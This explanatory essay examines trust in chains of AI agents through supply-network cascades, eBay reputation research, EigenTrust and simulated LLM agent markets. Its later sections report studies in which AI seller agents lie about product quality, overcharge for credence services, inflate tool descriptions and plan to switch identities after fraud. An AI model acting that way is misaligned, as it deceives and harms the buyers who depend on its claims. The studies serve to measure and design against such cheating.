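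Take a network in which every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Let s be the share of suppliers that are able to produce. A given supplier delivers if it is able to produce and the link works, which has probability xs. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xs)², so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xs)². It needs two inputs, so its own chance of producing is

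(1 − (1 − xs)²)².

At the start of the chain are firms that need no special inputs and always produce, so s = 1. With x = 0.85, the formula gives 96% for the firms that buy from them, 93% for the next stage and 91% for the one after that. The losses get smaller at each stage, and in a very long chain the share settles at the value where customers and suppliers do equally well:

s = (1 − (1 − xs)²)².

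For x = 0.85 that share is about 86%. As x falls, the share falls smoothly to 79% and then drops to zero.

The reason for the drop becomes clear if u stands for xs, the chance that a given supplier delivers. For any s above zero, the equation becomes

1 / x = u(2 − u)².

The right-hand side is largest when u = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. If 1/x is larger than that, no value of u satisfies the equation, so the network can keep working only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. Below this threshold, the share of working firms falls at each stage towards zero.

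Elliott and colleagues prove that a sudden drop of this kind occurs whenever firms need at least two inputs and have at least two possible suppliers for each. The threshold falls with more suppliers per input and rises with more inputs. If firms need only one input, there is no sudden drop. With two suppliers for that input, the share of firms that work is (2x − 1) / x², which is 33% at x = 0.55 and declines gradually to zero at x = 0.5. Similarly, false claims in a team start to spread only slowly when the growth condition is barely met.

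### A small overstatement near the threshold

Suppose an official reads reports that links work 85% of the time, calculates that 86% of firms will be able to produce, and decides that the network needs no further investment. If links actually work only 84% of the time, a network of unlimited depth produces nothing. The official would struggle to detect this error from past deliveries, because estimating how often links work to within one percentage point takes a sample of more than 5,000.

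This is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the unlimited depth. Applying the formula stage by stage gives the share of firms that work in shorter chains:

| Stages | x = 0.85 | x = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 87% |
| 10 | 87% | 83% |
| 20 | 87% | 79% |
| 50 | 86% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 86% | 0% |

Over five or ten stages, the overstatement makes a difference of only a few percentage points. Delegation chains among AI agents are unlikely to have 50 stages, so this threshold matters little for them. It might matter more for products such as aircraft, whose parts have parts of their own.

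Elliott and colleagues show that when each firm decides how much to spend on its own links, the network can settle exactly at the threshold under a range of conditions. A firm that makes its links more reliable pays the full cost, while many of the benefits go to its customers and their customers. A central planner with accurate information would never choose the threshold, because slightly stronger links would bring a huge gain. At the threshold, a slight weakening of every link, for instance because courts enforce contracts less reliably or credit becomes scarce, would stop production. The result is theoretical and does not show that any real economy is at the threshold.

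### Backups that nobody knows to use

Backups work in this model because a firm can use whichever supplier delivers. If a bad delivery looks the same as a good one, the firm will accept it and never turn to the second supplier. It is then no better off than a firm with one supplier per input, whose chance of producing correctly is (xs)². With x = 0.85, the difference appears within a few stages:

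| Stages | Failures visible, backup used | Failures hidden, backup unused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 72% |
| 2 | 93% | 38% |
| 3 | 91% | 10% |

The last column is based on the assumption that any bad input ruins the product. This was not true of Kobe Steel's metal, but it is closer to true for the contract review. If the planner can call two clause summarisers and the first returns a fluent but wrong summary, nothing prompts the planner to call the second.

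A buyer that left Kobe Steel might still have received false certificates from its new supplier. Mitsubishi Materials and Toray, two other Japanese materials suppliers, soon made similar admissions, Insurance Journal reported. According to the NRC notice, Japan's nuclear regulator eventually listed 12 manufacturers besides Kobe Steel that had reportedly engaged in improper conduct involving products that may have gone to Japanese nuclear facilities.

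## Reputation scores on eBay and in file-sharing networks

Kobe Steel's customers relied on certificates that the company wrote itself. A reputation score draws on reports from earlier buyers, so a seller has less control over it. Millions of people have used such scores to choose among strangers, and a caller could use them to choose among providers it has never tried. Research on these systems covers how buyers choose sellers and how sellers then behave, but not what happens when a buyer passes a bad purchase on to others.

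A reputation score should help buyers identify good sellers and deter cheating by reducing a cheat's future sales. Deterrence matters most where buyers rarely deal with the same seller twice, because a public record lets one cheated buyer warn everyone else. The threat of lost sales will not change how an honest but incompetent provider behaves, so callers can only learn to avoid it.

### Matched lots of postcards

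*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested whether buyers pay more to a seller with a good score. After each eBay auction, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. A user's score started at zero and was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. eBay displayed the seller's score on every listing.

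Earlier studies had compared sellers with different scores, but experienced sellers also write better listings and answer questions faster. To isolate the effect of the score, the researchers worked with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new accounts. Buyers got the same information and service from every account.

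The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers, since people who had rated the dealer before made up a larger share of bidders on the established account.

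In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two negative ratings. The dealer then listed 35 more pairs of lots. Accounts with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and accounts without them sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that negative ratings lowered prices.

eBay buyers had good reason to check a seller's past for bad ratings. In older eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had one such rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the bad ratings, because the listing displayed only the net score. Twelve positives and one negative appeared as 11, and a buyer had to click to learn more. A calling agent could read the whole record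 with almost no effort, but only if the registry publishes it.

### Sales and conduct after a bad rating

Bad ratings seem to matter more for sellers with a longer history. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

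The drop in sales may not come entirely from buyers reading the rating. A seller who has become careless or is losing interest in the business would collect bad ratings and sell less anyway. Later complaints arrive faster, perhaps because a seller with a damaged record has less to protect and makes less effort, or perhaps because buyers complain more readily once someone else has.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. One would expect this if some sellers stop caring about their score once they plan to quit, since a score can deter cheating only while a seller has future sales to lose.

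Sellers can also earn a good score for something other than selling. An earlier version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* describes sellers who built up positive ratings by buying things, which counted towards the same score. An agent could likewise earn good ratings for paying promptly and then use them to win legal work.

### Missing complaints and retaliation

Ratings on eBay were almost all positive. *Engineering cooperation*, by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, cites Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who found that the average seller had 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller 100%. A separate estimate found that about 21% of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied, so most dissatisfied buyers evidently did not say so in their ratings.

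Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so that unrated sales lower the score. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first made 110 sales and the second made 180. Both have 99% positive ratings, while the new measure gives them 90% and 55%. In a field experiment, eBay used the measure to rank search results for some buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site. The measure would need adjusting for AI agents, because a program might rate every job automatically or rate none.

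One reason for the silence was fear of revenge. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Where both sides left a bad rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases, typically within a day of the buyer. A bad rating hurt buyers too, since many also sold on eBay.

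The researchers compared two ways to prevent retaliation. Under blind feedback, neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the deadline has passed. The other design keeps the old two-way ratings but adds detailed ratings that only buyers give. Sellers cannot see these detailed ratings individually.

MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, already used blind feedback, and 19% of its buyers' ratings were not positive, compared with 1.4% on the US site. Differences in postal services or customs could explain part of that gap. A stronger comparison comes from RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, which switched to blind feedback in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, though average ratings hardly changed.

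To measure the effect on trade, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students buy and sell in a laboratory market, where the seller chose the quality of the goods after the buyer committed to a price. With the old system, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding detailed ratings by buyers increased the gains by 27%. Blind feedback increased them by 16%, which could be chance. It also reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from about 80% to 68%. Sellers could no longer encourage a positive rating by giving one first.

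eBay introduced the detailed ratings in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with relatively poor ratings before the 2008 change tended to get better ones afterwards, although they still ranked below the others. This suggests that some sellers could have done better all along and that a more honest score gave them a reason to.

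### Newcomers pay for cheap identities

A seller with a ruined score can open a new account. If buyers treat newcomers well, a cheat loses nothing by starting again, so buyers have to treat all newcomers with some suspicion. Friedman and Resnick calculated the loss this suspicion causes in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

In one model of reputation, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. A share α of the players leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them. When players cannot change their names, others can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates.

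When names are free, a veteran can cheat, gain 1, and come back as a newcomer. To prevent this, newcomers have to pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers with probability q, and newcomers put up with it until they become veterans. In a large population, the next round is then worth q(2 − α) less to a newcomer than to a veteran. A cheat is still around for that round with probability 1 − α, so cheating does not pay if

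(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If 10% of players leave each round, q has to be at least 1 / (0.9 × 1.9) ≈ 0.58, so veterans cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings. Some of what newcomers lose goes to veterans, but when a share α of players leaves each round, the group as a whole loses α / (2 − α) of the gains from cooperation. That is about 5% if 10% of players leave, and 11% if 20% do.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. For instance, veterans could punish newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. But in a large group somebody errs in nearly every round, so veterans would still punish newcomers nearly all the time.

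An entry fee could replace the dues, though a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor but honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then signs the new identifier without seeing it, as if signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The holder stays anonymous but cannot get a second identifier in that market.

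A once-only identifier can be issued to a person, who can prove that they are one person. For AI agents, it would have to belong to the operator, since one operator can run a thousand copies of an agent. Even then, the operator could get more identifiers by setting up new companies. Distrust of newcomers also hurts good new providers, which may have to accept low prices or small jobs before any caller trusts them with a contract.

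### How EigenTrust spreads trust

Members of file-sharing networks downloaded files directly from one another, and some sent fakes. Tracking reputations was harder than on eBay because no company kept the records. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed a way to combine members' opinions of one another that gives more weight to the opinions of members whom others trust.

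Each member starts with its own experience. It subtracts its bad downloads from another member's total of good ones, treats any negative result as zero, and scales the results so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Nobody can gain influence by submitting more ratings. If C is the table of these values, with each member's opinions in a row, the algorithm repeatedly updates the list of trust scores t by the rule

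t(next) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p.

The first part passes each member's score on to the members it trusts. (Cᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped.) The second part returns a fixed share a, the restart weight, to a few pre-trusted members listed in p, such as the network's founders. Without the restart, a group whose members trust only each other would keep any trust it received from outside, and could eventually absorb all the trust in the network.

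In an example network of four members, A trusts only B, B trusts A and C equally, and C and D trust only each other. A is the only pre-trusted member, and the restart weight is 0.2. A starts with all the trust. After one round, A gets 0.2 from the restart and B gets the other 0.8. In the next round, B passes on 80% of its score, half to A and half to C.

| Round | A | B | C | D | C and D together |
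|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 32% |
| Final | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 47% |

C and D end up with 47% of all trust, although only one outsider endorsed either of them. Each round, B sends the pair 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.235 ≈ 0.094, and the pair loses only the 20% that goes back to A. The two flows balance when the pair holds 0.094 / 0.2 ≈ 0.47. If C had no partner and trusted nobody, EigenTrust would send its trust back to A, and C would score only 0.15.

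B may have endorsed C in good faith after a few good downloads. D then gets a high score even though it has served only C, so one honest misjudgement can mislead every member that consults the scores. The false reputation spreads much as a failure does in a cascade.

A larger restart weight limits the damage. At 0.5, the closed pair gets 14% of the trust, but A alone gets 57%, so the scores contain less information about everyone else. Inventing more accounts does not help the pair, because a closed group of 100 would share the same 47%. The group would get nothing without an endorsement from outside.

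### Tests against collusion

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which a group of malicious members sent fake files and gave one another top ratings. EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files, since honest members had little reason to endorse the group. In a harder test, some of the group sent real files to earn trust and then endorsed the members that sent fakes, much as C could endorse D after behaving well towards B. EigenTrust still helped, and the group had to supply real files to stay trusted.

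The simulations assumed that the pre-trusted members were honest and that members could recognise a fake file after downloading it. A planner that receives a fluent but wrong clause summary would rate it as good.

Designers of trust systems had often tested them against sellers that cheat at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested several well-known systems against sellers that plan their cheating, and found that these sellers could still profit. They could do so by carefully choosing the sequence of honest and dishonest sales, without breaking into the system. A seller could cheat many buyers before the first complaint arrived, leave and return under a new name, or behave honestly on cheap items and cheat on expensive ones.

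A seller can exploit any score that counts all sales equally by cheating only on expensive items. A seller that completes 50 honest sales for a $1 profit each and then keeps $500 for an item it never sends has 98% positive ratings. Weighting ratings by price would help, although two colluding accounts can inflate their scores by making large sales to each other at little cost.

### What changes when the seller is an AI agent

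An eBay score describes a person or a small business whose habits change slowly, but an agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. Suppose a provider gets 950 of its first 1,000 jobs right, then switches to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time. After 50 more jobs, its lifetime score is still 93%. A score based on the last 50 jobs would show 60%, but short records are noisy. Even if a provider's true reliability stayed at 95%, its 50-job score would often be off by three percentage points or more.

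A registry could start a fresh record whenever an agent's model changes. Each update would turn an established provider into a newcomer, subject to the initial distrust that Friedman and Resnick describe, so operators would have a reason to delay improvements or hide them. If the new model passed a short screening test, the registry could carry over part of the old reputation.

Agents with separate names and rating records may run on the same model and make the same errors. A registry could measure that model better by pooling their ratings, but the operators would have to disclose which model each agent uses.

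A single score also hides differences between tasks. If a clause summariser is right on 98% of short contracts and 60% of long ones, and 90% of its jobs are short, its overall score is 94%. That score is accurate, but it would badly mislead a caller with a long contract. Separate scores for each task fix this, but each score then rests on fewer ratings, and someone has to decide which tasks count as similar.

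Perhaps the greatest difference is that agents would often do the rating. They don't share a buyer's embarrassment or fear of a quarrel. An operator could instruct its agent to retaliate, however, so a registry should probably keep ratings blind. Agents' ability to recognise bad work is more doubtful, since the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overrated finished patches.

Suppose callers notice one in five errors and rate everything else as good. A provider with 85% reliability would then get 97% positive ratings, and one with 95% reliability would get 99%. The ten-point difference in quality shrinks to two points, and 100 ratings each would not be enough to tell the two apart reliably. The scores would look much like eBay's, even if no caller withheld a bad rating out of politeness or fear.

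### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, applies these ideas to AI agents through three registries. Its developers proposed it in August 2025, and it went live in early 2026. The first registry gives each agent a lasting public identifier that points to a description of the agent, which can include its agent card. The second records ratings, and the third records the results of independent checks.

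Anyone except the agent's owner can post a rating, with labels for the kind of task, but an owner can easily get around this restriction by opening other accounts. Raters can choose whether to attach proof that they paid for the work. The specification says that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation, and leaves it to others to build scores that discount their ratings. It also states that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised skills work.

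The registry's built-in summary of ratings requires the caller to list the raters to count. This avoids the simplest fraud, in which many invented customers praise one agent, but each caller has to supply its own equivalent of EigenTrust's pre-trusted members. Useful raters for the contract planner would be ones that had compared the summariser's work with the original clauses, and a public rating alone does not show whether a rater did this.

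## Simulated markets in which AI agents buy and sell

In a simulated market, language models can play the buyers and sellers, and researchers can check every claim. Researchers studying eBay had to infer cheating from complaints because nobody knew the true quality of every item. In a simulation, researchers can also change one rule at a time, for instance by adding a warrant, a deposit that a seller loses if a buyer shows that an advertised claim was false. These experiments measure how false claims affect individual sales.

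### Ratings with and without warrants

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. In each round, sellers decided how many high- and low-quality items to make and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

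The platform fixed the prices. A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Lying about a low-quality item was therefore the most profitable choice:

| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
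| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings to go by. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, with an $8 deposit behind a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit. The table gives averages over five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
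| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality items sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Buyers gained more mainly because sellers sold about 149 more genuine high-quality items, which brought buyers $594. Buyers bought everything on offer in both versions, so these extra sales came from sellers listing more, though the experiment does not show why they did. False sales also fell from 13% of all sales to 3%, and avoiding about 32 of them at $4 each saved buyers another $127.

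Since every item sold at a fixed price, bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's income, and the most profitable strategy was to lie about every item. The GPT-4o sellers were much more honest, even though their instructions made profit the only goal and stated how much a false claim would earn.

### Why a deposit can deter cheating

Suppose buyers challenge a share p of false claims that carry a warrant. A false sale then earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, and an honest high-quality sale earns 4. Cheating stops paying when

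6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

The threshold is the $2 the seller saves by making the worse item, divided by the $8 deposit. A larger deposit would deter cheating with fewer challenges.

Buyers also have a reason to challenge, because a successful challenge pays $8 for a $1 fee and turns the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. A buyer should challenge if the claim has more than a one-in-eight chance of being false.

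The one-quarter threshold compares one false sale with one honest sale, but a cheat may be able to sell more items. Each seller could spend $18 a round on production, and $4 was enough to make one high-quality item or two low-quality ones. Two false sales earn 2 × (6 − 8p), which is less than the 4 earned from one honest sale only when p is above one half. Similarly, a provider that switches to a cheaper model could use the savings to take on more jobs, so callers would need to challenge more often or demand a larger deposit.

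A dishonest seller can also avoid risking a deposit by not offering a warrant. Buyers in TruthMarketTwin bought items with and without warrants, so sellers could lie without offering a warrant and still earn the full $6. In the version with warrants, the 14.0 false sales earned sellers $84, or exactly $6 each, which implies that no seller lost a deposit. The sellers seem to have responded to the rule itself, since none was punished under it. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers refuse to buy items advertised as high quality without a warrant, offering warrants benefits honest sellers but not dishonest ones.

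### Stated plans and actual conduct

The researchers also interviewed the sellers in every round of a ratings-only market, without storing the answers in the agents' memory. Every seller said it would sell low quality if this were the last round. In 63% of interviews, sellers chose to take a new identity after being told that fraud had ruined their ratings. In 43%, they planned to exploit new buyers at the start of the market, and in 16%, they planned to cheat while ratings were delayed.

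The sellers' conduct was less extreme than their answers. About 26% of their listings advertised low-quality items as high-quality, and they took a new identity about 11 times per run, out of at most 100 opportunities. The questions were also leading. Each offered only two answers, and the one about identity was worded as if every seller had committed fraud, whatever its record. The answers show that GPT-4o will endorse cheating in a scenario that invites it, but they don't reliably indicate how often it cheats.

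### Price-war pressure and communication between sellers

In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and posted a message about some financial pressure in their shared channel. The table gives the average number of false sales per run:

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

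Warrants barely helped under the price-war message. The paper attributes this to a price war reducing the profit on honest sales, but the price war existed only in the message, and actual prices and costs stayed the same. The message may have pushed sellers towards cheap production anyway, since with warrants they sold about 205 low-quality items per run, compared with 67 and 81 under the other two messages. The false sales again earned $6 each, so sellers paid no penalty for them. Results varied so much between the five runs that the real effect of warrants here could be larger, or zero.

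The ratings-only results complicate the main finding. With ratings only, false sales averaged 45.8 per run without a channel between sellers, and fewer than 10 with a channel and a message about pressure. That drop of about 80% is larger than the 69% drop from warrants. No run had the channel without a message, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. However, one passage in the appendix describes the first experiment as having the channel too, in which case the messages would be the main difference. The runs with interviews averaged 131.6 false listings.

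In markets with only ratings, the amount of cheating varied more than tenfold between setups that gave sellers the same payoffs. Warrants probably reduce cheating by GPT-4o, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which ratings-only market is the baseline.

### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learned what they had bought, but buyers of credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, may never learn whether they needed the work they paid for. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for such goods with four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

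Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6. A seller could undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers could tell when a problem remained, but not when they had paid for more than they needed.

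When sellers and customers met only once, sellers with no stated goal always planned to charge the high price for the cheap treatment. Customers stayed away, and the market collapsed. A liability rule that required sellers to solve the customer's problem brought all the customers back.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but the fraud continued. In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published results from nearly the same game played by people, which allows a comparison. In the table, reputation means that customers could recognise a seller they had used before. They never saw other customers' experiences.

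| Sellers | Big problems undertreated, without / with reputation | Possible gains from trade achieved, without / with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% / 64% | 13% / 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | almost 100% / 87% | 47% / 78% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own income | 100% / 100% | 50% / 19% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% / 5% | 89% / 85% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint income | 6% / 3% | 87% / 85% |

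Reputation had no consistent effect. It helped customers when sellers had no stated goal, but when sellers maximised their own income, it cut customers' total income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Customers kept returning to sellers that had cheated them as long as the price was low enough, so a record of past conduct is of little use to a caller that chooses on price.

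The sellers' instructions mattered far more. Telling sellers to care about fairness or joint income nearly eliminated undertreatment, although those told to be fair often overtreated. Sellers that maximised joint income charged so little that they lost money on average, so a company would be unlikely to give its agent that instruction.

Another rule let customers see which treatment they had received and made sellers charge for that treatment. It raised people's gains from 13% to 34%, but lowered the gains of GPT-5.1 agents without a stated goal from 47% to 9%. A strategic customer would compare the seller's profit on each treatment. At prices of 3 and 7, for example, both treatments earn the seller a profit of 1, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. The GPT-5.1 customers looked mainly at whether prices were low.

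AI customers also tended to choose the same seller. Without reputation, a seller that had any customers had on average about three of the four customers when AI agents played, compared with 1.5 when people played. If callers of AI services behaved the same way, one cheap and unreliable provider could supply most of them.

### False credentials and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested how buying agents respond to false credentials in a simulated market for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses added invented credentials to their descriptions, such as awards, certificates and a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Weaker models, especially GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the businesses with false credentials.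 The test does not show whether the resistant models recognised the credentials as false or ignored all credentials, in which case a genuine award would not help an honest business either.

The stronger models had a different weakness. When several businesses sent offers, every model accepted the first to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but in the contractor market it still accepted that offer 60% of the time, compared with 13% for the third.

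Other results suggest that taking the first acceptable offer can leave customers worse off when later offers are better. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. One possible reason is that longer lists led the agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which replied first. In the contract review, a provider running on a small, fast model could easily answer before a more careful provider.

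No one appears to have repeated this test of arrival times with models from 2026. The closest studies test list order, where the buyer sees all the options at once. In the Microsoft study, list order barely affected the stronger models, so the effects of arrival time and list order may be separate.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small or older models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took the hotels' features into account. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how sellers' marketing influences AI shoppers, reports a strong preference for the first option.

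### Sellers that rewrite their own claims

Even strong models may fall back on list order when tool descriptions stop being informative. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before every round. The sellers saw an example of what their tool returned and were instructed only to get the tool selected more often. The buyers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would succeed.

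All five seller models added claims about data that their tools usually did not return. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers succeeded about as often as before or more often. The sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more and copied the wording of popular rivals. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to the rate for random choice, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

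This resembles the collapse in the lemons model, except that buyers kept buying. In a shorter test on Amazon, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included one added sentence telling them to claim only what their tools returned. But the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave the sentence out.

The experiment links false claims to failed tasks, which most studies of tool descriptions do not. It probably overstates the damage, because each session ended as soon as the buyer chose a tool. In practice, a buyer would notice the missing data and could try another tool. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish records of what each tool returns, so buyers don't have to rely on its description.

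### What a warrant requires

A warrant works only if someone can check the claim, a buyer is willing to challenge it, and both sides trust whoever decides the dispute. TruthMarketTwin met all three conditions. Quality was either high or low, the platform revealed it to buyers after each purchase, and the platform's rulings were always correct.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market where agents had instructions to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. Even so, in 141 of the deals that the tested sellers agreed (15.4%), both sides confirmed a sale although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. A common problem was that sellers promised one item to several buyers. Buyers had inspected the item in 137 of the 141 deals, but the inspection tool only returned the quality recorded in the listing, so it could not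 reveal a false claim.

When Wang and colleagues told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share of bad deals rose to 33.4%, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. They then recalculated the earnings as if every inspection had exposed the problem and the buyer had walked away. Earnings would then have been $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the instructions to exploit others, so reliable inspections would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating.

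Delegated tasks differ widely in how easily a caller could prove a claim false:

| Task | How to prove the claim false | Suitability for a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | run the tests | good |
| Looking up a particular fact | compare it with an agreed source | good |
| Summary of contract clauses | have a lawyer compare it with the contract | possible, but finding errors is expensive |
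| Forecast | wait, then compare many forecasts with events | poor for a single forecast |
| Strategic advice | no agreed standard | poor |

The tasks best suited to warrants also need them least, because a caller that can test the code can refuse to pay for failures. A warrant helps when the caller pays in advance or when a bad result costs the caller more than the price.

If the clause summary names the wrong party, the error is easy to prove from the contract but expensive to find. If a lawyer charges $200 to check a summary and 15% of summaries are wrong, checking them to win the deposit is profitable on average only if the deposit is above $200 / 0.15 ≈ $1,333. The planner could instead wait for errors to surface in a dispute, but the provider's money might then be tied up for years.

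Like the charge for failure that Porter and colleagues proposed, a deposit on each result also penalises honest mistakes. If callers challenged every error, a provider with 95% reliability would lose $0.40 per job on average from an $8 deposit, and one with 55% reliability would lose $3.60.

The judge can also make mistakes. At TruthMarketTwin's prices, a dishonest buyer could profit from challenging true claims if the judge wrongly upheld more than one in eight such challenges. If the judge missed half of the false claims, buyers would have to challenge twice as many to deter cheating.

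### From a single sale to a delegation chain

Buyers in these markets bear the loss from a bad purchase themselves. In TruthMarketTwin, the $8 deposit equals the difference in value between a good item and a bad one, so it covers one buyer's loss. If the planner buys a bad summary and passes it to three others, and all four lose $8, the deposit covers only a quarter of the damage. It may still deter cheating, because deterrence depends on how much the provider saves by doing worse work, but the three recipients would not be compensated.

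TruthMarketTwin's sellers also knew the quality of what they sold. An agent in the middle of a chain may not know the quality of its own result, because part of it comes from another agent. If it had to back the whole result with a deposit, it would have good reason to check the other agent's work or ask that agent for a warrant. Responsibility could then pass back along the chain, but each step would need its own challenge.

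Suppose the planner hires agent A, which hires B, which hires C, and C saves $2 by doing bad work that nobody notices until it reaches the planner. Each agent has put down an $8 deposit with the one that hired it. If the planner challenges A half the time, A passes the claim on to B half the time, and B passes it on to C half the time, C loses its deposit in only

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

of cases. That is below the one-quarter threshold, so C still profits from cheating, although a challenge rate of one half would have deterred it in a direct sale. Letting the planner claim C's deposit directly would solve this, but only if the planner knew that C had done the work.
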